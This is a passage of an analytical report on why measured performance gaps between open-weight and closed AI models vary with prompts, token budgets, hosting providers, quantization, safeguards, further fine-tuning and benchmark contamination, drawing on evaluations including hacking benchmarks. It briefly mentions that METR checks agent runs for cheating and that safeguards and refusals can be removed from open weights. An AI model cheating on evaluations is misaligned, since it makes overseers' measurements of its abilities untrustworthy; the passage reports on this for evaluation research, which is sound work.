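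These models are old, and most leading models of both kinds now reason by default, so this distortion has probably shrunk. The study also can't separate the effect of openness from that of size, since Qwen3 4B is tiny. Searching for a better prompt can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, one of the two search methods lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. That method had only 35 questions to learn from and 35 to check its choices against.

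In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help rewrite the instructions separately for each of five models from 2024. They compared the models' rankings before and after the rewriting on eight sets of tasks. On average, only about 62% of model pairs kept their order (Kendall's τ = 0.23). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters rose to first place, ahead of three closed models. The ranking hardly changed (τ = 0.95) on a task that involved sorting requests to a digital assistant, where all the models already did well.

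However, five models form only ten pairs, so a single swap lowers τ by 0.2. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimisation only once, so some of the reshuffling may be due to chance.

Counting changes in rank exaggerates the importance of prompts. In *Brittlebench* (2026), one small change to the prompt, such as a typing error or extra quotation marks, altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But six models form 15 pairs, and a swap in any pair counts as a change. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, also measured the size of the changes, testing 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. Some models moved by as many as seven places in the overall ranking, but the typical model's score moved by only 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle often changed places, but the top and bottom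 groups stayed the same.

A small change in score can still affect the lag, because it can change which older closed model the open-weight model matches. The closed models it could match often have similar scores, like the models in the middle of the *MÖVE* ranking, even when they were released months apart.

### When a limit cuts off the answer

A limit on answer length can affect scores much more than the wording of the prompt. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested small Qwen models on GSM8K with limits of 192 and 768 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B solved 78.0% of the problems under the longer limit but only 19.5% under the shorter one, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 24.0% and 1.0%. Fine-tuned versions finished well within 192 tokens, so the longer limit barely changed their scores. The short limit mainly rewarded brevity, so fine-tuning seemed to raise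 the 9B model's score from 1.0% to 14.0% under that limit, whereas under the longer one it lowered the score from 24.0% to 14.5%.

Tests of leading models allow far more text, but a limit can still lower a model's score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual. The models ran in a common scaffold and could keep submitting new answers. In half of the runs, they were told whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual limit, taken as the highest published limit where these vary.

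| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks already had generous limits, so there was little left to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also made almost no difference on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The gain also depends on how the model can use the extra tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it didn't.

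The margins on the two large gains are 10 and 11 points, so some models probably gained much more than others. If every model had gained 12 points, the gap would have stayed the same. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier, while most of the newer ones were still gaining at higher budgets. That test had only 12 problems, but McFadyen and colleagues found more generally that newer models score higher at large budgets because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A tight budget therefore tends to hide part of a stronger model's lead.

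They tested no open-weight models, but AISI did and found a similar pattern. Its test The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Claude Opus 4.5. This put it almost seven months behind. A smaller budget that ended the runs at step 11 would have favoured GLM-5.2, making it seem only four months behind. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, reached step 17 on average with the same 100-million-token budget, according to NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

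AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

### Ten months from a larger budget

Lyptus Research's study of hacking ability reported the largest effect of a token budget on a leading model. As described earlier, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million. The Decoder reports that time horizons in the study have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the increase can be expressed in months of progress:

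> log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 months = 1.76 × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

The study also put the lag of open-weight models at 5.7 months, meaning the leading closed models could manage tasks about twice as long. The larger budget therefore had a larger effect than the lag. If a tester gave 10 million tokens to the closed model and 2 million to the open-weight model, the measured lag would grow to about 16 months. If only the open-weight model got the larger budget and gained as much from it, it would seem to be four months ahead.

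The larger token budget may explain only part of the ten months. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model therefore kept its earlier successes and got a second chance at its failures, as well as more tokens.

A rough calculation shows how much a second attempt might add. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved that last third half the time, rerunning its failures would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 58% with no change in the budget. Suppose also that the success rate falls from 50% to 35% when tasks become twice as long. The extra 8 points would then lengthen the time horizon by about half a doubling, or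 three months at Lyptus's rate. On these assumptions, about seven of the ten months would come from the larger budget, which is still more than the lag.

The larger budgets that METR and AISI tried changed their results much less. But METR started from a higher limit of 8 million tokens, and AISI checked only whether the same closed models were still the nearest match. The Lyptus result is best read as a warning about low limits, since 2 million tokens was probably too little for a model that could make good use of 10 million.

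### Equal tokens, money or time

"The same budget" can mean several things, and each favours a different kind of model. The simplest version counts every token a model reads or writes, as McFadyen and colleagues do. This total grows quickly in agent tests, because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn. CAISI instead uses the weighted count mentioned earlier:

> weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

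The total input includes everything the scaffold resends. The weights roughly follow providers' prices, which are highest for text the model writes and lowest for text it has already processed.

Two hypothetical agents each add 2,000 tokens to their history per turn. The first writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from its tools, while the second writes 1,500 and gets 500 back. Because each agent rereads its history every turn, it has taken in almost 10 million tokens after 100 turns. The table shows how many turns each can complete under different limits, counting only the tools' output as new input.

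| Limit | Agent that reads more | Agent that writes more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens of any kind | 50 turns | 49 turns |
| 500,000 weighted tokens | 138 turns | 123 turns |
| 100,000 output tokens | 200 turns | 66 turns |

Counting all tokens gives the two agents almost the same number of turns, while counting only output gives one agent three times as many as the other. CAISI's rule falls between the two. The size of a limit can also mislead, since 500,000 weighted tokens allow nearly three times as many turns in this example as 2.5 million ordinary ones. Readers can't compare two published budgets without knowing what each one counts.

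Giving each model the same budget in dollars favours open-weight models, sometimes by a large margin. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A tester could do about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 3% chance of reaching some goal, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 88%. Extra runs help much less if the model gets stuck at the same point each time. V4 Pro also made less progress on this simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model in cybersecurity.

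The price per token can also be misleading, because models need different amounts of text to solve the same task. AISI therefore compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

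Closed-model developers sell cheap models too. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that came closest on cost. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek's model was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An equal-cost comparison that includes only the most expensive closed models will therefore exaggerate the open-weight advantage.

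Giving every model the same time limit favours whichever one runs on faster servers. In two hours, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce at most 360,000 tokens, while one that writes 100 a second can produce 720,000. For an open-weight model, speed depends partly on which company or tester hosts it.

A time limit also counts the hours an agent's programs spend running, which a token limit does not. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which asks models to break encryption schemes, normally allows two hours per task. Given sixteen hours, Claude Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first group, up from 42. The paper attributes the gains to having time to build and run attacks, not to new ability in cryptanalysis. A model that found the right attack quickly but needed five hours to run it would fail under the normal limit, even if it had used few tokens.

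#### Reasoning settings

Most leading models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. McFadyen and colleagues set this to "xhigh" for Claude and "high" for GPT, and allowed both up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per response. Using the same label for both would not have guaranteed the same amount of reasoning, because each company defines its own levels.

Another option is to switch reasoning off for every model. Starace had planned to leave it on in the GAIA experiment, but switched it off for all five models after trial runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A model that depends heavily on reasoning would lose more from this than the others, so the gaps measured without reasoning could be quite different from the gaps with it.

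CAISI used the maximum reasoning setting for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as it later did for GLM-5.2. This should help on exam questions, where the model only has to give an answer. In CAISI's agent tests, though, everything the model writes counts in full against the token budget, so the extra reasoning could make an agent run out of tokens before it finishes. The effect on the lag CAISI measured would depend on how many runs ended at the limit.

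### Unequal tuning effort

A tester who puts more effort into tuning one model can widen or narrow the measured gap without breaking any rule about equal prompts or budgets. Starace recounts that in its original work on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did lighter work on the rest. METR presented its figures as reasonable lower bounds, which fairly describes each figure on its own. But the ratio between two lower bounds can be too high or too low if one is much closer to the true value than the other.

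Starace also cites an example of how much effort could matter. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared low and high elicitation as part of a forecast of AI agents' capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. If a tester had used low elicitation on one of two equally good models and high elicitation on the other, the measured gap would have been 29 percentage points. On CAISI's scale, this is about 210 points, or nearly four months of progress at the recent average rate.

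Differences of that size seem less common now on the same benchmark. In Liu and Han's experiments with 2026 models, three quite different scaffolds usually scored within a few points of each other. But all three were finished products, so the comparison doesn't show how much a careless set-up would lower scores.

Even modest tuning can change a ranking if only one side gets it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change its place on a leaderboard. A developer comparing a new model with its competitors can easily create the same imbalance, because its staff know their own model best and have little reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's.

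Testing models without any tuning is simpler, but it isn't neutral either. The maintainers of a public collection of AI tests chose this approach for consistency, and they concede in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) that untuned prompts may happen to suit some models better than others. The same could be true of the standard set-up that AISI used for its comparison.

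#### How METR tunes now

METR now goes through the same stages with every model. First it gets the model running, which for an open-weight model includes finding a provider that runs it correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks. It then tries the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, it runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Finally, it checks for cheating and whether the token budget was large enough. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

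A tester who adjusts a scaffold until the score stops rising partly fits it to those particular tasks, so a model that was tuned more would gain an advantage that disappears on new tasks. METR's procedure largely prevents this by keeping the two sets of tasks separate. It doesn't guarantee that every model ends up equally close to its best performance, because some models' faults are easier to find and fix than others'.

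Existing scaffolds can also carry over tuning done for earlier models. METR first developed the Triframe scaffold for OpenAI's o1-preview, which might help explain why Triframe suited GPT-5 better than Claude Opus 4.5. METR regards it as suited to reasoning models in general, not just OpenAI's, and two models are too few to show otherwise. Choosing a scaffold separately for each model reduces the problem, as long as each model has a suitable one available.

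METR was able to look for this kind of inherited advantage when it changed its testing software. In January, METR (2026) reported moving from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, a widely used system from AISI. It ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while the three Claude models showed no significant difference. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164, so Sonnet's lead grew from a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. That change equals about three months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023, with time horizons doubling every 131 days.

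Most of the difference comes from Sonnet's increase, though, which could be chance. When METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on its new, larger set of tasks, the advantage for OpenAI's models nearly vanished. o3's result was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, and GPT-4o's was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect.

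## What difference does access to the weights make?

A tester can choose the scaffold, prompt and token budget for any model. But who runs the model, which safeguards are on and who can train it further depend on who holds its weights (its trained parameters).

Someone testing an open-weight model can use the developer's service, pay another hosting company, or run the model on their own machines. Hosts make different trade-offs between accuracy, speed and cost, and their mistakes can lower the model's score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the choice of host is the largest source of variation in test results, especially for open-weight models.

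### How a host lowers a score

Tool calls are especially easy to break. A language model reads and writes one continuous text. The hosting software has to turn a conversation into that text, with markers to show whose turn it is, and then find the model's commands in the reply. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source hosting program. On a standard set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's copy of the model produced 218. There were three faults:

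- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so Kimi continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM turned empty messages into a small piece of code, which then ended up in the text that Kimi read.
- Kimi is supposed to label its calls in the form `functions.search:2`. If earlier messages used another form, it sometimes copied that and wrote `search:2`, and vLLM threw the whole call away.

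Fixing the main faults raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Another 318 calls still failed, some because Kimi had called tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. So part of Kimi's perfect record on that service is due to Moonshot's software. A closed model's score always includes the effect of any such software its developer runs, and outsiders can't separate that effect from the model's own performance.

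Hosts also limit how much a model can read or write, which cuts off long reasoning before the model answers. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and several hosts allow fewer. Others accept a higher limit but still cut the reply off. A shorter context window causes similar problems on tasks with long documents or long agent runs.

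Some hosts ignore the tester's settings. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Microsoft's Azure ran gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort regardless of what the customer had requested. The model scored 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 93.3% after Microsoft updated the software. Testers can also get the settings wrong. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to unsuitable sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is.

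These faults nearly always lower the open-weight model's score, so they make its lag look longer. Closed models can also lose points if the tester connects to them the wrong way. OpenAI reports that its models do up to 3% better on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface than through the generic one that most hosts support. But the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the generic one on another agent benchmark. A tester who treated all models identically by using the generic interface would therefore penalise MiniMax's far more than OpenAI's.

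### How much do hosts differ?

Several groups have compared hosts of the same open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checked tool calls in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026) started a regular comparison in August. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's results for GLM-4.6 on 15 hosts. The table gives a high and a low result from each of four comparisons. In the last row, the high score comes from a reference copy run by Artificial Analysis, not from a host.

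| Model and test | High | Low | Likely cause of the low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 93.3% | 36.7% | Heavily compressed model |
| GLM-4.6, GPQA Diamond | About 80% | Below 40% | Errors and cut-off replies |
| Kimi K2 0905, share of tool calls in a valid format | 100% | 72% | Format not enforced |
| gpt-oss-120b, tool-calling tasks | 37% (reference copy) | 22% | Handling of tool calls |

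A fall from 80% to 40% would equal nearly six months of progress on CAISI's scale, at the average rate given earlier. The first two rows show a bigger problem than a careful tester would face. The host with the lowest AIME score specialises in compressed models and advertises them that way. Epoch AI counted failed connections as wrong answers in order to compare hosts, but it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score. The last row is more worrying, because nothing crashes and the tester sees only a weak model. The difference between 37% and 22% equals more than two months of progress.

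Artificial Analysis sets up its reference copy according to the developer's instructions and compares every host with it. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched this copy within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. Hosts of GLM-5.2 did worse, and on a set of very hard questions, those with the tightest output limits got at most half the reference copy's score. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b typically produced about half as many tokens as the reference, so unusually short output is an easy warning sign for testers to check.

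Hosts also get better at serving a model with practice. Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for more than three months when Artificial Analysis published its results, which may partly explain why the model's hosts did so well. Most people want to know the lag as soon as a model comes out, when hosting faults are most common. If nobody repeats the test after hosts have fixed their software, the inflated lag stays on the record. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to its models so they can find such problems before release.

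Testers may not want to send private benchmark questions to a model's developer, even though the developer's own service is usually the most reliable guide to how the model should behave. They often use another host instead, which makes faults in running the model more likely. An open-weight model can therefore do worse on private tests than on public ones even if it was never trained on the public questions.

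The serving program can affect a model's score even when the host is competent. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on several of these programs, and one small reasoning model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points. The models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, but most of them were far apart in ability, so their order was hard to change. Shifts like these matter more when measuring a lag, which depends on models with similar scores.

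#### Speed

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 shows how much a fast server can help when a test has a time limit. It includes results on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models build cyberattacks, with limits of two and six hours. Z.ai adjusted the running times to each model's typical speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 completed 36. But Kimi K3 needs nearly six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 writes in two, and with six hours it completed 70. GLM-5.3 leads by 69 tasks if both models get two hours, and by 35 if both can write about the same amount.

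Even the speed isn't a fixed property of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's speed as 90 tokens a second. If Z.ai had used that figure, some of the slower successes might have missed the deadline.

### Does lower precision matter?

Hosts often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which engineers call quantization. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's roughly 750 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. At 8 bits they take up half as much, and at 4 bits a quarter. Parameters stored in fewer bits also move through the computer faster.

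Running a model at 8-bit precision seems to reduce its performance very little. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues that ran over 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Llama 3.1. With FP8, the 8-bit format that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, any loss was too small to distinguish from noise. With INT8, an older 8-bit format, performance fell by 1–3%.

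Compression might hurt agents more than models that only answer questions, because small errors can add up over a long run. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) found little sign of this. In four of five comparisons, the compressed and 16-bit versions solved the same number of runs, give or take one. In the fifth, the compressed version solved four more, most likely by chance. Compression also made most of the models faster. FP8 cut Qwen 3.5 27B's median run from 46 minutes to 25, so the compressed version could score higher under a strict time limit.

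Compressing a model to 4 bits can cause damage that its final score doesn't show. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested six open-weight models as customer-service agents, with 456 conversations for each combination of model, subject and precision. None of the final scores changed significantly between 16 and 4 bits. But calls to unavailable tools rose from 20% to 38% of all tool calls by one model, Gemma-4-31B, while its final score only fell from 66.7% to 65.4%.

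The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before ending the conversation, and Gemma usually recovered in time. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the limit were two, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Qwen3.6, which rarely made this mistake at full precision, was unaffected. Whether compression lowers a model's score therefore depends partly on the scaffold. A scaffold that stops soon after errors, as OpenHands did with Kimi K3, could turn a harmless loss of precision into a large gap.

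A model served in a low-bit format may still match the developer's original. The reference settings in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* use a 4-bit format for much of Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b because the developers supply them that way. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the host has compressed the model further than its developer did.

### CAISI's remedy

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through outside hosts. It used the developers' recommended settings for context length, output length, sampling, system prompt and reasoning. To check for mistakes, it reproduced each developer's published score on GPQA Diamond, as well as GLM-5.2's published score on AIME 2026.

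This protects well against gross errors and keeps private questions private, but it would miss smaller faults. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so GLM-5.2's score of 91.4% has a standard error of 2 points, and a fault that lowered the score by 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Moonshot AI also uses an earlier year's AIME because, it says, the long answers can reveal memory faults and losses from compression that don't show up in short tests.

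Neither benchmark tests tool calls. Even after the repairs to Kimi K2 on vLLM, 24% of its tool calls were invalid, and science questions probably wouldn't have revealed this. A severe fault of this kind seems unlikely in CAISI's tests, since GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, where it had to use tools throughout. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, so faulty tool calls can't explain all of its eight-month lag. Still, it would be sensible to add a few hundred tool calls to the check. Moonshot's own test suite for hosts includes tool calls, along with image and mathematics tests, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

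Another drawback of self-hosting is that it leaves out whatever the developer's service adds to the weights, such as Moonshot's Enforcer, while closed models in the same comparison are tested with their developers' additions. The difference appears small for V4 Pro, as DeepSeek's service scored only slightly above the self-hosted copy in Artificial Analysis' tests.

AISI used outside hosts for its open-weight models, so its results are more exposed to hosting faults. A tester can try to verify an outside host. *DiFR* (2025) does this by measuring how far the host's output departs from that of a trusted copy. In a small audit of companies offering Llama 3.1 8B, Groq's output was close to that of the 16-bit original, while three others diverged more. A divergence is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that scores will be lower, because it can come from something harmless, such as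 a different way of formatting the conversation.

### Which safeguards are on?

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse certain requests. They can also run separate programs that read the requests and replies and block some of them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained refusals but not these programs.

In the capability tests of its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place but ran the models without system-level safeguards, the programs that surround a model. The comparison therefore shows how capable the models are as their developers trained them. It doesn't show what the public can get from the closed models, because their public versions have those safeguards. It also doesn't show the most that someone could get from GLM-5.2, because CAISI didn't test a version with its refusals removed.

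Safeguards can lower a model's score because a benchmark normally counts a refusal as a failure. A test of hacking ability looks much like a real attack, so a safeguard that works as intended will often block it. In a long agent task, a single block partway through can waste all the earlier work. Suppose a closed model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks and an open-weight model 45%. If the safeguards on the public version of the closed model block a fifth of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, its score drops to 48% and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3, with no change in either model's ability. On CAISI's scale, a lag of about two months would become one of less than two weeks.

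Safeguards should matter much less in tests of mathematics or bug fixing, which rarely look dangerous. In cybersecurity and biology, researchers who can use only the public versions may underestimate the closed models. CAISI needed versions that the public can't buy and most independent testers can't access.

Trained refusals could also distort CAISI's comparison, but they probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's scores by much. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. AISI also found that safeguards hardly affected its tests of open-weight models. If trained refusals lowered the closed models' scores more, the measured gap in cybersecurity is slightly too small.

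Published tables don't always show which safeguards were on. Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 include a column for "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", a Claude model. The label seems to mean that another model took over when Fable didn't answer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the same cybersecurity scores to Claude Mythos 5, so a reader comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude can't be sure which version produced them.

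### Training the model further

Anyone with enough computing power can continue training an open-weight model. Only the developer of a closed model can freely train it further, although some developers sell limited fine-tuning to customers. Testing an open-weight model as released therefore gives a lower bound on what people can eventually do with it. AISI said it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, but this was a judgement, because it didn't tune them to measure how much they would gain.

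GLM-5.3 shows how much additional training can improve a model. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a huge body of text practises tasks and gets feedback. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The table shows Z.ai's own scores for both models. The last column converts each gain into months of progress on CAISI's scale, at the average rate of 54 points a month.

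| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 6.8 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 4.2 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 59.9 | 73.0 | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 0.8 |

The conversion is rough, especially for scores near zero and for benchmarks that give partial credit. But the gains clearly differ a lot between tasks, and some are as large as the lags testers report. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points, and GLM-5.3 leads Opus 4.8 by 9.

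Z.ai reported these figures itself, and training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks may explain some of the gains. It describes the test settings for GLM-5.3 in detail but not always those for GLM-5.2, so some of the difference could also come from better elicitation. On ExploitBench, at least, Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 looks sound, since CAISI measured 21.4%, close to the 24.4% Z.ai got by counting more generously.

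#### Could an outsider have done the same?

Access to the weights of GLM-5.2 is probably not enough to reproduce Z.ai's training. Interconnects reports that Z.ai used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power than before. An environment is a simulated workplace with an automatic way of judging the result, and a developer needs a great many of them. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying that the new tasks resemble "real units of expert work" more than coding exercises. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't get the environments, the tasks, the computing power or the software for running the training at scale.

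The hardware needed for training is also a barrier. A common way of training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, because it stores the parameter, its current correction and a history of earlier corrections. A model with 750 billion parameters therefore needs about 12 terabytes, 16 times as much as it needs to run in FP8. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small set of added parameters, but they may not achieve as much.

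Evidence of what outsiders can achieve comes mainly from the much smaller models described earlier. Fine-tuning raised some of their scores considerably, with the largest gains in the scaffold that had supplied the training examples, but lowered others. In one experiment, the examples came from a larger open-weight model, GLM-4.7. Someone tuning the best open-weight model has no better open model to copy from, so they would have to learn from a closed model or rely on trial and error.

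But an outsider doesn't have to match Z.ai at everything. A criminal group that cares about only one kind of attack could put all its effort into that, and might get further on it than a developer who also wants the model to write reports and fix bugs. GLM-5.3's gains therefore can't be used to predict what outsiders will achieve with GLM-5.2, and outsiders may exceed them.

Release dates allow a rough estimate of how much fine-tuning could shorten the lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Even an outsider with all of Z.ai's resources could not have started fine-tuning GLM-5.2 before its release. Outside fine-tuning could therefore have produced a model as capable as GLM-5.3 at most two and a half months before the planned release, minus the time spent training. Losing that much time would still be serious for a defender counting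 on four months to repair a system.

Closed-model developers can train their models further too. The public sees the result as a new release or not at all, and according to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than their Chinese competitors do. A tester who fine-tunes only the open-weight model will therefore narrow the measured gap. That is reasonable for comparing what an attacker could build from downloaded weights with what the attacker could rent. Comparing the maximum capability of both models would require giving the closed model the same extra training, which only its developer can do.

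## Do leaked questions and training for benchmarks make open models look closer?

Open-weight models look further behind on tests whose questions are private. Researchers who applied the threshold-crossing method to 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4–6 months on the nine public ones and 8–10 months on the eight private ones. One explanation is that open-weight models have benefited more from leaked questions or training for the public benchmarks. If so, lags estimated from public benchmarks are too short, perhaps by half.

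Help can take several forms. Consider again the bug report about Django's date filter:

- The model's training data included the bug report and the published fix, so the model remembers the answer.
- The developer trained the model on thousands of similar bug fixes, though not on this one.
- The developer made several versions of the model and released the one that scored highest on the benchmark.
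- The model found the fix online while it was taking the test.

Remembering an answer and looking it up are both contamination, and neither helps a model fix a new bug. Training on similar tasks teaches a real skill, which benefits a buyer who needs bugs fixed, but the score will mislead anyone who reads it as a sign of general ability.

When a developer chooses the version of a model that scores highest, luck can look like improvement. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 3 points too high. Keeping the questions private makes this selection harder, but *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that developers still have an incentive to try many versions and publish only the good results.

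Private questions also protect against remembered and looked-up answers, but they protect much less against training on similar tasks, because developers can often guess what kind of task a private test contains. According to Interconnects, companies across the industry routinely buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail, and Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, since they affect its share price. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new practice environments, which their followers, often in China, can buy later at a steep discount. If a supplier can build an environment that mirrors a benchmark, the followers can keep up on that benchmark.

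### Public and private tests differ in other ways

The 17 benchmarks don't form matched pairs, so these results can't show how much of the extra four months comes from secrecy and how much from subject or difficulty. The lag was longest on reasoning tests, and all three of those were private. The private set also included FrontierMath, which poses very hard mathematics problems, while the public set included school mathematics and general-knowledge questions that leading models mastered long ago.

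The public and private benchmarks also differed in who ran the tests. On six of the nine public benchmarks, at least some scores came from developers or other outside submitters, who could choose a set-up that suited their model. Each private benchmark generally had a single evaluator that ran the models itself. These evaluators often ran open-weight models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and faults at those hosts can lower scores. Both differences would make the private lag longer than the public one even if no questions had leaked.

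Some of the private tests weren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing closed models on the ARC-AGI benchmarks' "semi-private" set requires sending its questions to outside servers. Any leak by these routes would favour closed models and lengthen the private lag. The four-month difference is therefore weak evidence that leaked questions helped open-weight models, although it doesn't rule out that leaks raised their public scores.

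### The same models on a public and a private test

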